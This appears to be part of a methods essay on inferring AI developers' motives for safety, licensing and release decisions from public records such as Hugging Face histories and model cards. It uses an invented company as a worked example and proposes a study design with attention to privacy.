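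## Can public records show why a decision was made?

Public records often show what a developer did, when, and what reason it gave. They seldom show that this reason caused the decision, because the evidence for that is mostly in private messages and people's memories. Researchers can still rule out some explanations if they work out in advance what each motive would lead a developer to do.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

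Suppose Tarnwell, the invented company from earlier, removes virology papers from its training data. A researcher could make four claims about this, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Tarnwell mentioned safety | A sentence about biological risks in the model card |
| Tarnwell recognized a tradeoff | An engineer's comment that the model will be worse at undergraduate biology without the papers |
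| A decision followed | A data-cleaning script that removes the papers, in the version Tarnwell used for the release |
| Safety caused the decision | Signs that Tarnwell would have kept the papers if it had not been worried about misuse |

The codebook described earlier covers only mentions and recognized tradeoffs. Scripts, licenses and release dates can show that a decision followed the worry. Showing that the worry caused the decision is harder because it requires knowing what Tarnwell would have done without it.

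Perhaps a publisher had also threatened to sue over some of the papers. The researcher could then check what else Tarnwell removed. If Tarnwell dropped virology papers from every publisher but kept botany papers from the publisher that threatened to sue, safety is the better explanation. If it dropped everything from that publisher and kept other publishers' virology papers, the threat probably mattered more.

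A decision made by several people may have no single cause. Suppose Tarnwell's managers vote three to two to remove the papers. Two of the three are worried about misuse, and the other is worried about the lawsuit. If either worry had been absent, the vote would have gone the other way, so both caused the decision. The announcement will probably mention only one.

### What the Hub keeps and what it loses

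In *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2023) set out a plan for testing whether the Hub was a good source for research. In the finished study, which has the same title, Ait and colleagues concluded that it was, particularly for research on how people discuss and share models. The Hub is less suitable for studying how developers build models, since teams usually keep their code on GitHub and upload only the finished model. The Hub's interface for automated data collection doesn't supply the links between the two sites, so researchers have to look for them in the text of the cards.

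Most repositories have little history to study. In October 2023, when the Hub had 381,240 public models, Ait and colleagues found that only 7.84% had any threads, and 77% of those threads were pull requests (proposed changes to the files). Among repositories of all kinds that were at least six months old, 85.65% had no more than one month of activity. By February 2026 the Hub had about seven times as many models, so these shares may have changed. Popular repositories are much better sources, since 96 of the 100 most-liked had threads. But Hugging Face added discussions only in May 2022, so a missing thread about an earlier release doesn't show that nobody objected at the time.

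The version history records changes to model files and cards, along with commit messages. It doesn't record past download counts, as Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024) point out in *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*. If a company tightened its license after a surge in downloads, a researcher could date the new license, but could date the surge only if someone had been saving the counts.

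Even the text that survives may have been edited. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, people with write access to a repository can edit other users' comments there, so a company could soften a complaint about its own model.

Owners can also squash a repository's history into a single commit. In *test-squash*, a test repository owned by the Hugging Face employee meganariley, the one remaining commit has a message that identifies it as a squash. A researcher can see that the owner squashed the history, but not what the earlier versions contained. A squash is also poor evidence of concealment. A reply in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* describes it as a method for power users who want fewer commits.

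Some repositories disappear. During the research for *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), 95 of 52,227 repositories became inaccessible, perhaps because their owners had deleted or renamed them. Losing 0.2% of repositories would hardly affect a count of licenses, but those 95 could include most of the cases relevant to a study of withdrawn models.

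A single crawl of the Hub misses such cases. *Learning From the Best* used a list of 2,669,509 public models from February 28, 2026, and downloaded the current card of each. This is fine for studying popularity, but it leaves out models deleted before that date and warnings removed from cards before the download.

### Decisions that leave no record, and records that mislead

Developers make many decisions in meetings and on chat servers that outsiders can't access. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews in which one practitioner said team members "keep track of unwritten details in their heads." If Tarnwell's engineers agreed over lunch to skip a test, even a complete copy of the company's files might not show it.

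Models that a company never releases cause a more serious bias. Suppose a company considers ten models, publishes eight with warnings, and withholds two as too dangerous without announcing it. A researcher who studies its repositories will find eight warnings and no refusals, and may conclude that the company never withholds a model for safety reasons, when it withheld two of the ten. GPT-2's delay is well known only because OpenAI announced it.

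Copied text can make one decision look like many. Gao and colleagues found identical passages about ethics in many model cards, so they grouped near-identical passages and analyzed one document from each group. Many cards also carried a disclaimer that Hugging Face's staff, not the model's developers, had written them. A researcher who overlooked the disclaimer would attribute Hugging Face's concerns to the developers.

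Companies also write for regulators and investors. Casper and colleagues tell researchers to watch for "openness washing" and "safety washing," in which a company exaggerates how open or safe its models are. A legally required statement can be better evidence of facts than a voluntary one, because the company may face a fine for lying, but it is worse evidence of motive. If Tarnwell added a section on catastrophic risk the week a law took effect, it may have done so only to comply.

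### Three readings of "no mention"

Casper and colleagues found almost no reports of several safeguards for open-weight models, and they give three possible explanations. Developers may not be using the safeguards, they may be using them without saying so, or effective methods may not exist yet.

These explanations can overlap. A developer may skip a safeguard because no good method exists, or may try one, find that it ruins the model, and not report the attempt. The best explanation probably also differs between safeguards, since developers lacked good methods for tamper-resistant training but not for staged releases.

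Outsiders can check some of these explanations without the developer's help. They can check whether a company staged a release by comparing the date its paid service opened with the date it released the weights. They can look for data filtering by testing whether the model knows much less virology than similar models do. A large gap would suggest filtering, although the developer may have removed virology papers for another reason. Tampering tests leave no trace in the published weights, so if a developer hasn't disclosed whether it ran them, only staff and outside reviewers can say. Researchers have to read the technical literature from the time of the release to judge whether a good method existed.

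### One commit, two possible motives

Suppose Tarnwell releases a larger model, Tarn-90B, under Apache 2.0 with a very short model card. Six weeks later, Tarnwell adds a section on phishing to the card and replaces the license in a single commit. The new license bans fraud and requires any company that sells access to the model to get Tarnwell's written permission. Tarnwell says it made both changes for safety, while critics say it wants a share of the hosting revenue.

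| | If Tarnwell is mainly worried about phishing | If Tarnwell mainly wants hosting revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows a report of misuse or a bad test result | The change follows a rival's cheaper hosting offer, or comes just before Tarnwell opens its own paid service |
| Scope | Tarnwell screens requests on its own service too | The rules apply to other hosts, and Tarnwell's own service has no screening |
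| Exemptions | Hosts that screen requests get permission | Hosts that share revenue get permission |
| Later changes | Tarnwell tightens the terms when someone finds a new way around the refusals | Tarnwell drops the terms once a newer model makes this one unprofitable |

Much of the most obvious evidence fits both explanations. Tarnwell gives up nothing by banning fraud, and a company that wanted revenue would have good reason to add a risk section to make the license look responsible.

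The shared date is also weak evidence that the two changes had the same motive. Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues studied more than 200,000 commits from over 50,000 models in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) and found that developers tend to save significant changes, especially to documentation, for a new release. Tarnwell's engineers may have finished the risk section weeks earlier and waited for the lawyers.

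Permissions would tell the researcher more. Suppose four hosts apply.

| Host | Screens requests | Shares revenue | Safety motive predicts | Commercial motive predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Approval | Approval |
| B | Yes | No | Approval | Refusal |
| C | No | Yes | Refusal | Approval |
| D | No | No | Refusal | Refusal |

Tarnwell's answers to A and D don't show which motive it had, since both motives predict the same answers. Approving B and refusing C would support the safety explanation, and the reverse would support the commercial one. If Tarnwell approved only A, it probably cared about both.

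Outsiders would see only some of these answers. An approval soon becomes public because hosts advertise the models they offer, but a host that doesn't offer Tarn-90B may have been refused or may never have applied. The most useful public observation would therefore be that host C, which screens nothing, offers the model with Tarnwell's permission. Z.ai's review clause for GLM-5.3 would be a good real case for this test if the company published which hosts it had approved and why.

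A researcher can put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose the two motives seem equally likely at first. The license changed a week after a news story about phishing, and the researcher estimates the chance of such timing at 60% under a safety motive and 30% under a commercial one. Then Tarnwell approves host C, for which the estimates are 10% and 60%. Multiplying the starting odds by the two ratios gives the new odds of a safety motive:

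1 × (0.60 / 0.30) × (0.10 / 0.60) = 1/3

Odds of one to three mean a 25% chance that the motive was mainly safety. The percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the timing and the approval are independent once the motive is known. It also leaves out other explanations, such as an insurer's demand for both changes. But the calculation shows why one revealing approval can outweigh suggestive timing. Researchers should write down their estimates before looking at the evidence, because almost any pattern can seem to fit a motive afterward.

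### A study of decision episodes

No published study appears to have coded how developers trade safety, openness and capability against one another across a representative sample of releases. The closest is perhaps a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues, who started with 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face and analyzed 265 by hand. But they studied which ethical topics developers write about, and their Hugging Face documents came from the 2,000 most-downloaded models.

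A small team could fill this gap by studying decision episodes. An episode would include everything public about one choice, from the first sign that the developer was considering it until the terms were settled. For gpt-oss, it would run from OpenAI's announcement in March 2025 to the release in August and include both delays. A study that counted model cards would record only one document for this whole episode.

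The team would need a random sample of ordinary releases to learn how often tradeoffs occur. Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch suggest dividing models by field, file size and popularity, then drawing at random from each group. Five fields and four levels each of size and popularity make 80 groups. They set the popularity levels by quartile, but fixed bands, such as under 200 downloads, would work better because the median repository in Ait and colleagues' data had no downloads or likes.

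A random sample will contain few delays or withdrawals, so the team should compile a separate list of these from news reports, old announcements and notices on disabled pages. The team could also compare monthly crawls of the Hub to find models that vanished without an announcement, after ruling out those that were only renamed. These cases can show how difficult decisions unfold, but the team shouldn't add them to the random sample when estimating how common such decisions are.

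For each episode, the team would save the technical report, the discussion threads, the GitHub history and every available version of the model card, license and announcement, and put them on one timeline. If the exact time of a change is unknown, the timeline should show the earliest and latest possible times. It should also mark known gaps, such as a squashed history.

Two people would then code the stated reasons without knowing who the developer was or what it eventually did. Others would record the actions without reading the reasons. A coder who knows that a company delayed a model would be tempted to read a vague sentence about responsibility as the reason for the delay. Even with names hidden, many coders would recognize Llama from a few lines of its license, so they should note when they have guessed the developer.

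Studying 60 randomly chosen releases and 60 known delays, restrictions or withdrawals is manageable. If collecting the documents takes four hours per episode and two coders spend an hour each, the total is 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. Recording the actions and interviewing people would take more time.

The interviews should come last. Tang and colleagues began theirs with broad questions about a developer's experience and then followed up on details. The same order would work here, because people who see the timeline first may fit their memories to it. After they give their own account, the interviewer can show them the timeline and ask about anything that doesn't match. The most useful questions are about which options the company rejected, such as a stricter license or a longer delay, and how many finished models it never released.

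Interviewees may misremember a decision or defend one they regret. Their accounts are more convincing when a message from before the decision supports them, or when people who disagreed at the time describe the decision the same way. The reasons for many decisions will still be unknown, and the team should report how often this happens.

Causal claims about groups of releases may be easier to establish. Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch recommend cohort studies, which follow similar models over time. A team could compare models whose developers received a public report of misuse with similar models whose developers did not. If the reported models got stricter terms much more often, the reports probably had some effect on average, though a hidden difference between the groups could still explain the result. The comparison would not show why Tarnwell changed its license.

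Publishing the plan first, as Ait and colleagues did, would make it harder for the team to choose its categories after seeing the answers. Ait and colleagues also listed where their finished study departed from the plan, so readers could judge the changes.

### People in the threads

*The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), a study of activity on the Hub, used only public data from the official interface. That is a sensible minimum, but a public comment can still identify its writer. Anyone who searches online for a quoted sentence may find the thread, the username and perhaps the writer's employer.

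Lauren Oakden-Rayner received hateful messages after criticizing GPT-4chan, and a study that quotes a less prominent critic in a safety dispute could expose that person to the same treatment years later. Researchers should normally paraphrase users' comments, search for the paraphrase to check that it doesn't lead back to the thread, and ask permission before quoting. They don't need to take these precautions with a company's official announcement.

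Removing employees' names isn't enough to keep them anonymous. If a paper says that one engineer at a small company opposed a release, colleagues will know who it was. The researchers could instead report that staff disagreed, without giving the person's role or the company's name.

The public has a good reason to know what a safety warning said, even after the company deletes it. But if a user deletes an angry comment, the researchers should usually remove it from their copy too, even though this makes their analysis harder to repeat. They can publish the codes and counts, and share the remaining threads only with other researchers who agree to protect the people in them.
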